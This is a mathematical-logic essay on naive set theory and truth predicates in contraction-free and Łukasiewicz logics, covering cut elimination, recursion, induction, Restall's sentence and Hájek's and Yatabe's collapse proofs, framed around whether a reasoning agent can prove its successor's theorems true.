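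In ordinary logic, the usual argument that the rewriting ends is that it replaces each lemma with simpler ones. This argument fails for naive sets, because the rewriting replaces the lemma t ∈ {x : A(x)} with A(t), which can be a longer formula. For example, it replaces Russell's r ∈ r with r ∉ r, which contains r ∈ r.

Terui measures the size of the whole proof instead. When a rule pools the assumptions of two branches, their sizes are added, but when the branches share the same assumptions, only the larger size counts. Rewriting a lemma about membership deletes the two steps that introduced the set, so the proof gets smaller however complicated A(t) is. The other cases also shrink it. This argument would fail with contraction, because a lemma proved once could be used twice. Rewriting it would then require two copies of its proof, and the new proof could be larger than the original.

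This argument needs only ordinary induction on the size of the proof. Shirahata (1999), in *Fixpoint theorem in linear set theory*, concludes that the set theory must be much weaker than Peano arithmetic, whose consistency proof requires induction up to ε₀.

Cut elimination also makes the theory constructive. If the theory proves "A ∨ B", it proves A or it proves B. If it proves that something satisfies a condition, it proves that some particular term does.

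### Equality and Grishin's collapse

The theory defines s = t to mean that every set containing s also contains t. Equal terms can replace each other in any formula. The theory proves s = t only when s and t are the same expression, symbol for symbol, so it can't even prove that t ∪ u = u ∪ t. Two sets can therefore have the same members without being provably equal, much as two different programs can do the same thing.

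Unlike other formulas, equality obeys contraction. Shirahata derives this from (s = s) ⊗ (s = s), which is a theorem because each half is. Using the assumption s = t only once, we can replace the second s in both halves with t, which gives (s = t) ⊗ (s = t).

This is harmless until one adds *extensionality*, the principle that sets with the same members are equal. Grishin showed that contraction then holds for every formula. Let A be any sentence, V the set of everything, and {x : A} the set defined by A, where x doesn't occur in A.

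1. If A holds, then everything belongs to {x : A}, so {x : A} and V have the same members. By extensionality, {x : A} = V.
2. If {x : A} = V, then {x : A} contains everything, and in particular the empty set. By comprehension, A holds.
3. So A is equivalent to the equation {x : A} = V.
4. Equations obey contraction, so A does too.

Curry's argument then works, so the theory is trivial. Shirahata also considered a weaker rule, which identifies two sets only when the theory proves without further assumptions that they have the same members. That rule is also inconsistent if the logic allows infinitely long conjunctions and disjunctions, but Shirahata left the question open for the ordinary finite logic.

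Losing extensionality is a serious drawback for anyone who wants a foundation for mathematics, and Terui calls it hopeless to treat the theory as a replacement for standard set theory. The loss may matter less to an agent reasoning about programs and proofs, since it deals with finite expressions, which the theory's notion of equality suits well.

### Recursion and the numbers

What the theory does well is circular definition. The *recursion theorem* states that for every condition A(x, y) there is a set T for which the theory proves

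x ∈ T ↔ A(x, T).

So one may define a set by a condition that mentions the set itself. The construction resembles the diagonal lemma. Define

- F(y) = {w : ⟨w, y⟩ ∈ y},
- S = {z : for some x and y, z = ⟨x, y⟩ ⊗ A(x, F(y))},
- T = F(S).

The statement x ∈ T is equivalent to ⟨x, S⟩ ∈ S by the definition of F, and that is equivalent to A(x, F(S)) by the definition of S. Since T is F(S), this is A(x, T). Recovering x and S from the pair ⟨x, S⟩ requires using an equation several times, which is allowed because contraction holds for equations.

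The theorem yields a set N with

x ∈ N ↔ x = 0 ∨ (x is the next number after some member of N).

The usual step-by-step definitions of addition and multiplication give sets in the same way. The theory proves t ∈ N exactly when t is a numeral, meaning a term for a standard number such as 0, 1 or 2. It also proves every true Σ₁ sentence of arithmetic and no false one. A Σ₁ sentence states that some number passes a test that a finite computation can carry out, as in "this program eventually halts". No algorithm can decide which programs halt, so none can decide what the theory proves.

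Proofs of general laws about numbers usually need induction, which N doesn't support. The equivalence that defines N makes something a member exactly when it is 0 or the successor of a member. The standard numbers satisfy this, but so would the standard numbers together with an extra object that is its own successor. Induction holds for the smallest collection that satisfies the equivalence, and the recursion theorem doesn't guarantee that N is the smallest.

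Yatabe constructs such an object in *On the crispness of ω and arithmetic with a bisimulation*. Let the next number after y be {y}, and use the recursion theorem to define an object *fix* with the same members as {*fix*}. Yatabe loosens equality so that two objects count as the same if they behave alike when one repeatedly steps back to the previous number. *fix* is then its own next number. Proving that *fix* is a number would require tracing it back to 0, but stepping back from *fix* never reaches 0. Refuting it would require ruling out every stage of the same endless regress. So the theory can neither prove nor refute that *fix* is a number. By the property of "∨" mentioned above, it can't prove "*fix* is a number or *fix* is not a number" either. Yatabe then adapts the argument to N itself, with strict equality, and concludes that the theory can't prove that N is crisp.

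### Why induction can't simply be added

The standard definition of the smallest collection is that x is a number if x belongs to every set that contains 0 and is closed under "next number", meaning that it contains the next number after each of its members. This definition is nearly useless without contraction, because a proof can use each copy of an assumption only once. Each step to the next number requires another copy of the assumption that the set is closed, and with one copy we can only prove that 0 and 1 are numbers.

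Adding the induction schema as an axiom does too much. Ghosh shows this for arithmetic with an argument that uses a single cleverly chosen formula. Let B be any sentence, and let A(n) say the following:

- A(0) is trivially true,
- A(1) is B,
- A(2) is B ⊗ B,
- A(n) is trivially true for larger n.

A single assumption of B is enough to prove each step from A(n) to A(n+1). The step from 0 to 1 holds because its conclusion, A(1), is B itself. For the step from 1 to 2, A(1) supplies one B and the assumption supplies the other. Later steps are trivial. So B implies "for every n, if A(n) then A(n+1)", and the induction schema then gives A(2), which is B ⊗ B. This restores contraction for every B. Each step needs only one copy of B when proved separately, but the schema lets us use all the steps together.

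Ghosh proves that in arithmetic the result is ordinary Peano arithmetic. In naive set theory, the same argument restores contraction for sentences about membership, which makes every sentence provable. The theory therefore cannot include the full induction schema.

Ghosh's own system of arithmetic has the induction rule instead, for all formulas but with no side assumptions, so the proof of the step can't use B. The functions the system can prove total (to have a value for every input) are exactly the *primitive recursive* ones, which a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. Peano arithmetic can prove many more functions total. The rule yields the schema for formulas whose quantifiers are all bounded, because the system proves "A ∨ ¬A" for each of them, and any formula with that property obeys contraction. The system has no naive sets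 and no truth predicate.

### Two ways to recover some induction

Combining induction with naive sets requires adding a way to control the copying of assumptions. Jean-Yves Girard found one in *Light linear logic*. He designed a logic in which the time needed to eliminate cuts doesn't depend on how complex the lemmas are. Naive comprehension can make lemmas arbitrarily complex, but in such a logic this doesn't prevent cut elimination.

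In *Light Affine Set Theory*, Terui (2004) worked this out for a simpler logic with two new operators, ! and §. The sentence !A is a version of A that a proof can use any number of times. In Girard's earlier linear logic, !A implies A. Terui's logic can't allow this implication, because comprehension supplies a sentence D equivalent to !¬D, and the implication would turn D into a new Russell paradox. Instead, !A implies §A, a marked version of A that can't be copied.

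The definition of the smallest collection now works. Terui's N contains x if, for every set α,

!(α is closed under "next number") → §(0 ∈ α → x ∈ α).

The operator ! lets one use the closure assumption as often as necessary, and § marks the result. Terui uses this to derive *light induction*, which lets one conclude §A(t) for every t in N from A(0) and a proof of A(n+1) from A(n). If the proof of the step used a side assumption B, the conclusion depends on !B. Ghosh's argument then yields only that !B implies §(B ⊗ B), which the logic already permits.

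Each use of light induction puts another § in front of the conclusion, and these marks limit how far inductions can build on one another. In Terui's proofs, the statement that addition always has a value has one § in front of it, and the statement for multiplication has three. Terui's main theorem is that a function on strings of 0s and 1s is provably total in this theory exactly when some program computes it in polynomial time. To show that every such function is provably total, Terui simulates the program inside the set theory. The converse uses a translation from each proof to a program that finishes within a polynomial number of steps, with an exponent that depends on how deeply the proof nests ! and §. Exponentiation is not provably total because its values are too long to write down in polynomial time. Relaxing one law so that !A and !B together give !(A ⊗ B) would make exponentials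 and towers of them provably total.

Petersen instead left the connectives unchanged and, in 2000, added a new inference, called Z, to a contraction-free logic with naive comprehension. Z isn't finitary, because it treats a certain infinite collection as completed, but Petersen showed that the system remains consistent. Three years later he proved that Z suffices to show that every primitive recursive function is total. These are the same functions as in Ghosh's arithmetic, but Petersen's system also has naive sets. Z doesn't seem to be enough to prove that the Ackermann function is total, since that function grows faster than any primitive recursive function. Petersen later strengthened Z to obtain a form of nested double induction, which is enough for the Ackermann function and others like it.

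Both systems prove more than the bare theory, but they are far weaker than Peano arithmetic, which proves that much faster-growing functions are total.

### Which stronger logics tolerate self-reference

Another option is to strengthen the logic and see how much can be added before the paradoxes return. Terui (2026) studies this for propositional logic. The test is whether a logic stays consistent when every formula A(p) has a *fixed point*, a sentence P with P ↔ A(P). The Liar is the fixed point of "not p".

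| Logic | Key feature | Consistent with all fixed points? |
|---|---|---|
| FLew | no contraction | yes |
| FLew with parallel contraction | A ⊗ B → (A ⊗ A) ∨ (B ⊗ B) | yes |
| Any logic with finitely many values | n − 1 copies of A imply n copies, for some n | no |
| Gödel logic | full contraction | no |
| Product logic | values of A and B multiply in A ⊗ B | no |
| Łukasiewicz logic | ¬A has the value 1 minus that of A | yes |

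With n truth values, repeatedly combining A with itself can lower its value but never raise it, and the value must stop falling by the time there are n copies. So n − 1 copies of A imply n copies. Let Q be a fixed point equivalent to "n − 1 copies of Q are absurd". Then n copies of Q are absurd, because one copy implies that the other n − 1 are absurd. Since n − 1 copies imply n, n − 1 copies are also absurd. This is equivalent to Q, so Q is a theorem. A theorem can be used any number of times, so we can use Q n − 1 times and derive an absurdity. Restall's *How to be Really Contraction Free* (1993) had reached a similar conclusion about naive comprehension in finitely valued logics that have a conditional.

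Product logic uses all the values from 0 to 1, yet it fails because of its negation. If A has a value above 0, ¬A has the value 0, and if A has the value 0, ¬A has the value 1. No value equals its own negation, so the Liar cannot have a value. In Łukasiewicz logic, the Liar can have the value ½. Its connectives are all continuous, so Terui can use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to find values for every other fixed point too.

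Łukasiewicz logic is also *maximal*, meaning that adding any further law of propositional logic makes it inconsistent with fixed points. Each consistent stronger logic refutes, for some m, a combination of m copies of R ↔ ¬(R ⊗ … ⊗ R), with m copies of R inside the brackets. The fixed-point principle provides an R for which this equivalence holds. Terui leaves open whether other maximal logics extend FLew in a different direction.

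Naive comprehension supplies all these fixed points, so a logic that fails this test also fails for sets. Passing doesn't guarantee a consistent set theory, because sets also involve quantifiers. Restall conjectured in 1993 that a sufficiently thorough absence of contraction would be enough for naive set theory, but two graduate students at Monash University later refuted this. The question is open for Łukasiewicz logic itself.

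### What an agent could prove about a successor

An agent that reasons in FLew set theory can recognize any particular proof that its successor finds, because "the successor's theory proves A" is a Σ₁ sentence, and the agent can prove any such sentence that is true.

Such an agent is also safe from the procrastination paradox. If it proves that some agent in the sequence will press the button, then, because the theory is constructive, it also proves this of a particular term, which must be a numeral. So a particular agent, at a standard step, provably presses the button, and since the theory proves no false Σ₁ sentence, that agent does press it. The same reasoning shows that the theory can't be ω-inconsistent. The theory may be unable to exclude strange objects like *fix* from its numbers, but its existence proofs never depend on one as the example. Several stronger theories of truth lack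 this guarantee.

However, the agent can't prove that everything its successor proves is true. The recursion theorem lets it define a set of true arithmetical sentences, with a clause for each connective. But to show that everything the successor proves belongs to that set, the agent needs induction on the length of proofs, which the bare theory lacks. Light induction isn't enough, because its step may use the induction hypothesis only once, and the soundness argument needs it twice at each use of detachment.

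A stronger "for all", which supplies a separate copy of the claim for each instance, doesn't repair this. Elia Zardini proposed quantifiers of this kind in the 2010s, but they are inconsistent with the naive rules for truth and comprehension. The inconsistency comes from sentences in which the quantified variable doesn't occur. Quantifying such a sentence gives as many copies of it as one wants, so the quantifier works like Girard's original !, including the implication from !A to A that brings back Russell's paradox.

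Even where light induction applies, its conclusions carry the mark §. If §A is a theorem, then so is A, so someone reasoning about the system from outside can remove the mark. The agent can't remove it in the middle of an argument, because §A → A, together with the law that !A implies §A, would again give !A → A. Weaver's assertibility system, which lacks release, has a similar limitation. Light affine set theory does, however, guarantee that a successor whose decision procedure is provably total in the theory will decide in polynomial time.

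It is easier for a classical agent to trust one that uses naive set theory than the reverse. The consistency proof for FLew set theory uses only ordinary induction on the size of proofs, so an agent with Peano arithmetic can carry it out and then show that every Σ₁ sentence the theory proves is true. A classical parent could therefore rely on a successor that uses naive set theory when it proves that some search will succeed. But the successor would be a much weaker reasoner than its parent, as in the descending sequence from S₇ to S₀.

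## A truth predicate with degrees of truth

Naive set theory without contraction left the agent with too little arithmetic to reason about proofs. In Łukasiewicz logic, numbers and proofs can stay classical, and only sentences that contain the truth predicate can have a value between true and false.

### The connectives

The value of a sentence is a real number from 0 (false) to 1 (true), and every theorem must have the value 1. Here *a* and *b* are the values of A and B.

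| Sentence | Value |
|---|---|
| ¬A | 1 − *a* |
| A → B | 1 if *a* ≤ *b*, otherwise 1 − *a* + *b* |
| A ∧ B | the smaller of *a* and *b* |
| A ∨ B | the larger of *a* and *b* |
| A ⊗ B (strong "and") | *a* + *b* − 1, or 0 if that is negative |
| A ⊕ B (strong "or") | *a* + *b*, or 1 if that is more than 1 |
| for all n, A(n) | the infimum: the greatest number that no A(n) falls below |
| for some n, A(n) | the supremum: the least number that no A(n) exceeds |

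Detachment is valid, because if A and A → B both have the value 1, so does B. Contraction is invalid, because if A has the value ½ and B has the value 0, then A → (A → B) has the value 1 but A → B has only the value ½.

The T-schema requires T⟨A⟩ to have the same value as A, so the Liar's value must equal 1 minus itself, which makes it ½. Other self-referential sentences need other values. For example, a sentence Q that is equivalent to ¬(Q ⊕ Q) has the value ⅓. Terui shows that for every rational number above 0 and up to 1, some self-referential sentence can have only that value.

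Smith (2010), in *Curry's paradox, Łukasiewicz, and Field*, uses Curry sentences to show why the logic needs infinitely many values. A sentence C equivalent to "if this sentence is true, then 0 = 1" has the value ½. A sentence equivalent to "if this sentence is true, then C" must have the value ¾, the next in the series ⅞, and so on. Smith also objects that nobody has explained what all these values mean. Łukasiewicz introduced a third value for statements about the future that nothing has settled yet, and it's hard to see how there could be infinitely many degrees of being unsettled. This is a fair objection to the logic as an account of truth, but an agent might not care, provided that the theorems it acts on are reliable.

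### Arithmetic stays classical

Restall proved that Peano arithmetic becomes classical in this logic, so statements about numbers cannot have intermediate values, even though the table alone would allow them. The proof uses only the induction rule and the usual axioms.

The proof begins with "x = 0 or x ≠ 0". This holds for 0, and it holds for every x + 1 because x + 1 is never 0, so by induction it holds for all numbers. An induction on two variables then shows that for every y and z there is a w such that y = z is equivalent to w = 0. If z is 0, w is y, and if y is 0, w is z. The w that works for y and z also works for y + 1 and z + 1, since y + 1 = z + 1 exactly when y = z. So every equation is crisp, and so is every arithmetical sentence, because the connectives and quantifiers never produce an intermediate value from 0s and 1s.

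The induction schema therefore holds for arithmetical formulas. An agent that uses this logic can reason about programs and proofs exactly as a classical agent does, and Löb's theorem still holds.

### How Brouwer's theorem supplies the values

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that every continuous function from a cube of any finite dimension to itself maps some point to itself. In one dimension, this means that the graph of a continuous function from the interval [0, 1] to itself must meet the diagonal y = x. The graph of the Liar's function, 1 − x, meets it at x = ½.

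Hájek, Paris and Shepherdson (2000), in *The liar paradox and fuzzy logic*, asked whether one can add a many-valued truth predicate with the T-schema to classical Peano arithmetic. Brouwer's theorem shows that this is consistent. Clemens (2008), in *Minutes*, of a seminar at the University of Connecticut, outlines the argument:

1. A proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many instances of the T-schema, say those for the sentences A₁ to Aₖ.
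2. Take the standard numbers, and guess a value for each of T⟨A₁⟩ to T⟨Aₖ⟩. Let T have the value 0 for every other sentence.
3. These guesses determine the value of every sentence in the language, including A₁ to Aₖ themselves. So there is a function that turns any k guesses into k results.
4. The function is continuous, so by Brouwer's theorem some guesses agree with their results. With those guesses, all k instances of the T-schema hold, and the proof can't reach a contradiction.

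Step 4 depends on the connectives. Logicians have studied many definitions of a strong "and" on the interval, called *t-norms*, each with its own conditional. Terui points out that Łukasiewicz's is the only one that makes all the connectives continuous. A single discontinuous connective would bring the paradoxes back, as the negation of product logic does.

Quantifiers also preserve continuity here, although the infimum of infinitely many continuous functions need not be continuous. T applied to any number has either the value 0 or one of the k guesses as its value, so each formula yields only finitely many different functions of the guesses, whatever numbers we substitute for its variables. The infimum of finitely many continuous functions is their minimum, which is continuous. Naive set theory has no such limit on the number of unknowns, which is one reason its consistency in the same logic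 is still open.

### Which form of induction survives

The same construction shows that the induction rule is safe even for formulas containing T. If A(0) and every A(n) → A(n+1) have the value 1, then the value of A(n) never drops from one standard number to the next, so every A(n) has the value 1.

The axiom schema, by contrast, can have instances that are not fully true. Suppose the value of A(n) starts at 1 and drops by 0.1 at each step until it reaches 0. Every A(n) → A(n+1) then has a value of at least 0.9, but "for all n, A(n)" has the value 0, so the induction axiom for A has the value 0.1. This is the paradox of the heap, in which taking away one grain never seems to matter. Adding the schema for formulas with T would restore contraction for every sentence, by Ghosh's argument, and Curry's paradox would then make the theory trivial.

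The full induction rule is consistent with the T-schema, but adding both to Peano arithmetic doesn't make any new arithmetical sentences provable. Brouwer's construction works over any model of Peano arithmetic, standard or not. For a given n, a formula yields one of finitely many functions, and which one it yields is an arithmetical question, so ordinary induction covers it and the induction rule still holds. Any arithmetical sentence that Peano arithmetic can't prove is false in one of these models, so the enlarged theory can't prove it either. Barrio and Da Re write in *Truth without Standard Models* that the theory proves more true arithmetic than Peano arithmetic does, which seems to conflict with this construction.

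### Restall's sentence

Each finite set of instances has a model with standard numbers, but the whole T-schema does not. Write Rⁿ for the strong conjunction of n copies of R. Restall's counterexample is in effect a sentence R with

R ↔ for some n, ¬T⟨Rⁿ⟩,

or "for some n, the n-fold strong conjunction of this sentence is false". The diagonal lemma supplies R, because a program can compute the code of Rⁿ from n.

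Suppose that the numbers are standard, and try some values for R.

- If R has the value 1, every Rⁿ has the value 1 too. None of them is false, so R must have the value 0.
- If R has the value 0.9, each further copy takes away 0.1. R² has the value 0.8, R³ has 0.7, and R¹⁰ has 0. So one of the conjunctions is completely false, and R must have the value 1.

A value of 0.999 only postpones the failure to the thousandth copy. No value works.

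The problem arises because R's conjunctions keep losing value as long as R's value is below 1. Having infinitely many sentences is not enough to cause it. In Yablo's paradox, each sentence in an infinite list states that all the later ones are untrue, and every sentence can have the value ½.

Brouwer's construction can satisfy the instances for R¹ to R⁹ because it gives T⟨R¹⁰⟩ the value 0 by default. R is then true, and so are R¹ to R⁹. If we add the instance for R¹⁰, the instance for R¹¹ fails instead. If we add all the instances, the failure has to occur beyond every standard number.

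So the theory has models, but R has the value 1 in all of them, because any lower value would make Rⁿ completely false for some standard n, which would raise R to 1. R¹, R², R³ and so on are then all true. But R requires some Rⁿ to be untrue, so that n must be non-standard. The T-schema therefore makes the theory ω-inconsistent.

In *Curry's paradox and ω-inconsistency*, Bacon (2011) proves a similar sentence inside the logic, without mentioning truth values. The proof needs a rule form of compositional truth and a law for moving "for some n" out of a conditional, which some weaker logics lack.

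An agent using such a theory is in much the same position as the agents who never press the button, but the arithmetical sentences the theory proves are still true, because every finite part of the theory has a standard model. So if "some agent will press the button" is an arithmetical sentence about the agents' programs and the theory proves it, some agent will press the button. The agent's false expectations concern statements about truth, which are the statements it needs to judge a successor.

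Yatabe, whose work on *fix* was discussed under naive sets, has defended theories of this kind. According to Barrio and Da Re, Yatabe traces the ω-inconsistency to *co-induction*, a method for defining endless objects such as infinite streams of data, and argues that giving up these theories would mean giving up a useful tool. Barrio and Da Re reply that co-induction doesn't have to rule out the standard numbers. They take a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is true, and it's true that it's true, and so on for ever", which is endless in the same way, and show that arithmetic can keep the standard numbers when this sentence is added. They also mention Kripkean theories of truth that allow such definitions and still have standard models.

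Their own main objection is that a truth predicate for arithmetic should not change what the numbers are. If every model of the theory is non-standard, then in every model the predicate "is a sentence" applies to elements that code no actual sentence, and T applies to some of them as well. Similarly, "is a proof" applies to elements that code no actual proof. So when an agent with this theory makes a claim about truth and "all proofs", the claim can't be only about the proofs that a successor could write down.

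### When truth must commute with the connectives

The T-schema gives T⟨Rⁿ⟩ ↔ Rⁿ separately for each standard n. It doesn't connect T⟨Rⁿ⟩ with T⟨Rⁿ⁺¹⟩ when n is a variable, so a model can let the conjunctions fail somewhere among the non-standard numbers. Compositional truth takes away that freedom. Hájek and colleagues proved that the theory becomes contradictory if truth must also commute with the connectives. With Restall's sentence the contradiction looks like this:

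1. R, as above.
2. T⟨R⟩, from line 1 by the T-schema.
3. For every n, T⟨Rⁿ⁺¹⟩ ↔ T⟨Rⁿ⟩ ⊗ T⟨R⟩, by the **compositional law** for ⊗.
4. For every n, T⟨Rⁿ⟩ → T⟨Rⁿ⁺¹⟩, from lines 2 and 3.
5. For every n, T⟨Rⁿ⟩, from lines 2 and 4 by **induction**.
6. ¬R, since R states that some Rⁿ is untrue.

Hájek and colleagues used a sentence λ that is true if, for some z, the z-fold strong disjunction of ¬λ is true. This is Restall's sentence with the negation moved inward. (Clemens describes the repeated operation as strong conjunction, but then λ could simply have the value ½.)

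Line 3 is a claim about the codes of all the conjunctions at once, including any non-standard ones. Line 5 applies induction to a formula that contains T. Smith lists both as ingredients of the contradiction, while Barrio and Da Re mention only compositionality. The derivation above needs both, although the induction rule is enough without the schema. If induction covered only arithmetical formulas, this argument would stop at line 4, and truth could still fail at some non-standard number.

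### What this means for the soundness argument

The soundness argument needs both compositional truth and full induction, but in Łukasiewicz logic one can't add both to the T-schema.

An agent can't avoid the problem by finding a cleverer proof. Suppose its theory proves R. The theory then also proves, by ordinary arithmetic, that every Rⁿ is provable, because a proof of Rⁿ needs only n uses of the proof of R. But R states that some Rⁿ is untrue. So the agent can prove that its theory has an untrue theorem, and it must conclude the same about any successor that uses that theory. Barrio and Da Re point out that the classical theory FS has the same defect, since it refutes the statement that all its theorems are true.

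An agent can still trust a weaker successor. It is consistent to add the compositional laws for arithmetical sentences alone, together with the statement that each such sentence is either true or not, because in Brouwer's construction these sentences keep their ordinary truth values whatever the guesses are. With the full induction rule, the agent can then prove that every theorem of Peano arithmetic is true, and so rely on a successor that reasons in Peano arithmetic. But a classical agent can do the same with a truth predicate restricted to arithmetical sentences, so degrees of truth give no advantage here.

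### Attempts to repair the theory

One response is to give up quantifiers. Hartry Field proved that a language without quantifiers that can name its own sentences can have a truth predicate in this logic without changing the facts about anything else. *Infinitesimally False* quotes Field calling this "in some ways the most successful theory we've considered so far". But an agent can't state the soundness argument in such a language, because every step of the argument is about all axioms, all rules or all proofs.

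Another option is to change what the quantifiers mean. Fjellstad and Olsen (2020), in *IKT^ω and Łukasiewicz-models*, treat "for all" as an infinitely long strong conjunction and "for some" as an infinitely long strong disjunction. They found that the resulting models are incompatible with naive truth. To see why, take a sentence U equivalent to "for some n, U is not true", where n does not occur in "U is not true". The value of "U is not true" is the amount by which U falls short of 1, and the strong disjunction adds infinitely many copies of that amount, up to a maximum of 1. If U is even slightly below 1, the total is 1, so U must be 1. But if U is 1, the total is 0, so U must be 0.

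*Infinitesimally False*, a forum essay by Abram Demski and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, adds more truth values instead. If R referred only to conjunctions of up to nine copies of itself, it could have the value 0.9, because R⁹ would then have the value 0.1 and the negation of R⁹ would have the value 0.9. With a limit of N copies, the value would be 1 − 1/(N+1). The essay takes N to be an infinite number from *nonstandard analysis*, a rigorous theory of infinitely large and infinitely small quantities, so R's value is infinitesimally less than 1.

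This also requires redefining the quantifiers. With infinitesimals, the sequence 1, ½, ¼, … has no greatest lower bound, because if ε is below every term, so is 2ε. The essay therefore defines "for all" as the minimum over N sentences.

The authors raise several doubts about this, without proving them. They suspect that they may have produced an endless series of theories, each able to express truth only for smaller ones, which would be Tarski's hierarchy again. They also worry that if quantifiers cover only N things, addition is defined for at most N numbers, and the theory has fewer numbers than Peano arithmetic. N itself might not be one of them.

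The worry about missing numbers seems decisive. Hájek and colleagues derived their contradiction within the logic, and the new truth values obey the same logical laws, so they alone can't block it. Some principle about numbers or truth has to fail, and in the essay's model it is the principle that every number has a next number. The value of R depends on there being a last conjunction, Rᴺ, and adding one more copy would change the value R must have. The model also doesn't make the numbers standard, since Rⁿ is infinitesimally close to true for every ordinary n and drops noticeably only when n is infinite.

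The extra values also don't allow a connective whose value jumps, such as the negation of product logic. Replying to a comment on the essay, one author accepts this as "a real compromise", and notes that the language can still express connectives as close to that negation as one likes. Demski says the essay is mostly for fun, but suggests one serious use. People who want to interpret what an AI is thinking about may need a theory of meaning, and if Tarski's theorem applies to that theory, they might be able to interpret only systems that are in some sense less capable than they are.

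## Naive set theory with degrees of membership

Łukasiewicz logic allows a truth predicate alongside classical arithmetic and the induction rule, provided that truth need not commute with the connectives. Cantor–Łukasiewicz set theory applies the same logic to sets, adding only naive comprehension. Petr Hájek named the theory and worked out much of what it can prove.

Membership in this theory comes in degrees. Russell's set r belongs to itself to degree ½, because r ∈ r must have the same value as its negation. If rₙ is the set of all x satisfying n copies of x ∉ x joined by the strong "and", then rₙ belongs to itself to degree 1/(n + 1). The theory cannot express "x belongs to y fully", because the set of all things that don't fully belong to themselves would bring back Russell's paradox.

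Equality has no degrees. As in the set theory without contraction, sets are equal when they belong to exactly the same sets, and equations obey contraction. In Łukasiewicz logic, a sentence that obeys contraction must be crisp, because two copies of a sentence with value *a* together have the value 2*a* − 1 (or 0, if that is negative), which is lower than *a* whenever *a* is between 0 and 1. Pairs and ordered pairs therefore behave as they do classically. Extensionality still makes the theory trivial.

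### Numbers without induction

The recursion theorem again gives a set N such that x belongs to N exactly when x is 0 or the successor of some member of N. Here 0 is the empty set and the successor of y is {y}.

The theory proves that 0 is not the next number after anything, that different numbers have different next numbers, and that x belongs to N exactly to the degree that {x} does. Hájek defined addition and multiplication as relations between three numbers, and proved enough about them to code formulas as numbers and construct self-referential sentences. The theory is therefore undecidable and incomplete if it is consistent. Incompleteness takes an unusual form here because sentences have more than two values. There are sentences A and B for which the theory proves neither A → B nor B → A, so it doesn't determine which is at least as true as the other.

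In every model, 0, 1, 2 and so on belong fully to N. Other objects may also belong to it, perhaps only to some degree, and the model need not have a set containing only the standard numbers. Restall's proof that arithmetic in this logic is classical can't be used here, because it uses induction. So the set theory lacks the truth theory's main advantage, which was to let an agent reason about programs and proofs in the ordinary way.

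### Hájek's collapse theorem

The obvious remedy is to add induction. Hájek considered a cautious form of it, a rule that lets one infer "A(x) for every x in N" after proving A(0) and

for every x, A(x) ↔ A(x + 1).

This rule is weaker than the usual induction rule, because one must prove the step in both directions. In 2005 Hájek proved that if the set theory is consistent, it remains consistent when we add the rule for formulas that don't mention N. He also proved that the theory becomes trivial if the rule is extended to formulas that mention N.

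The restricted rule is safe. Suppose the theory proves both premises for a formula A that doesn't mention N, and let N* contain x to the degree that "x ∈ N ∧ A(x)" holds. Then N* satisfies the same defining condition as N, and the theory allows "N" to name N* instead. Everything in N* satisfies A at least to the degree that it belongs to N*. This argument fails if A mentions N, because changing what "N" names also changes the meaning of A.

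The restricted rule is of little use to an agent that wants to trust a successor, because it doesn't cover the formula "every proof with at most n lines has a true conclusion". Numbers code proofs, so that formula mentions N.

Hájek proved the collapse by developing arithmetic inside the extended theory, constructing a truth predicate there, and showing that it commutes with the connectives. Hájek, Paris and Shepherdson had already shown that such a predicate leads to a contradiction.

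### Yatabe's short proof

A proof that takes about a page appeared in 2009 in Yatabe's *Comprehension contradicts to the induction within Łukasiewicz predicate logic*. It begins with Hájek's observation that induction makes N crisp. To see this, apply the rule to the formula "x ∈ N ⊗ x ∈ N". The formula holds of 0, and it holds of x exactly to the degree that it holds of x + 1, since x and x + 1 belong to N to the same degree. The rule therefore gives

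x ∈ N → (x ∈ N ⊗ x ∈ N).

This is contraction for membership in N, and in this logic contraction implies crispness.

Yatabe then uses the recursion theorem to define a set of pairs ⟨n, x⟩ in which n is a number. Read "⟨n, x⟩ is in the set" as "stage n holds of x". The definition is:

- Stage 0 holds of x exactly when x ∉ x.
- Stage n + 1 holds of x exactly when (x ∈ x → stage n holds of x).

Let R be the set of all x such that some stage holds of x.

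Stage 1 is therefore x ∈ x → x ∉ x, stage 2 is x ∈ x → (x ∈ x → x ∉ x), and so on. With contraction, every stage would be equivalent to x ∉ x, and R would be Russell's set. Without contraction, later stages are easier to satisfy, because stage n requires only that n + 1 copies of x ∈ x are jointly absurd. So R ∈ R amounts to "for some n, n copies of this sentence are jointly absurd", which is Restall's sentence again.

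The first half of the proof shows that R belongs to itself.

1. R ∈ R → (for some number n, stage n holds of R), by **comprehension**.
2. For some number n, (R ∈ R → stage n holds of R), from line 1 by a law of Łukasiewicz logic that moves "for some n" out of a conditional.
3. For some number n, stage n + 1 holds of R, from line 2 by the definition of the stages.
4. R ∈ R, from line 3 by **comprehension**.

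The second half shows that no stage holds of R.

5. Stage 0 does not hold of R, because stage 0 is R ∉ R and line 4 refutes it.
6. For every n, stage n + 1 holds of R exactly when stage n does. Stage n + 1 is the conditional "R ∈ R → stage n", and its antecedent is a theorem. (If n is not a number, neither is n + 1, and both stages fail.)
7. For every number n, stage n does not hold of R, from lines 5 and 6 by **induction**.
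8. R ∉ R, from line 7, because N is crisp.

Lines 4 and 8 contradict each other, so the theory is trivial. The proof never uses contraction as a general rule. Line 6 can use R ∈ R for every n because R ∈ R is a theorem, so one can prove it again whenever it is needed.

Line 8 would not follow if N were fuzzy. Suppose some object n belonged to N only to degree ½. By line 7, if n is a number, then stage n fails, but this conditional would still be fully true if stage n held to degree ½. So we could not yet rule out that some stage holds to a degree above 0. When N is crisp, either n is a number and line 7 applies fully, or n is not a number and there is no stage n.

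The proof also shows why Hájek had to keep N out of the induction formulas. The formula "stage n does not hold of R" mentions N only because every stage is required to have a number. Without that requirement, the safe form of the rule would apply to this formula, and one could still prove that some stage holds of R and that no stage in N does. But these results are compatible, since they imply only that the stage that holds has an index outside N.

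### Why induction is enough to cause the collapse

Restall's sentence leads to a contradiction in a theory of truth only if the theory combines induction with a compositional law that connects T⟨Rⁿ⁺¹⟩ with T⟨Rⁿ⟩ for all n at once. A theory can leave out that law and keep the induction rule.

This choice is not available in set theory, because comprehension applies to conditions that contain variables, so the definition of the stages is already a general law about every n. Line 6 follows from that law without any further assumption about truth or membership. Avoiding line 6 would require restricting comprehension, which would defeat the purpose of the theory. Yatabe describes the result as a conflict between general recursive definition and induction.

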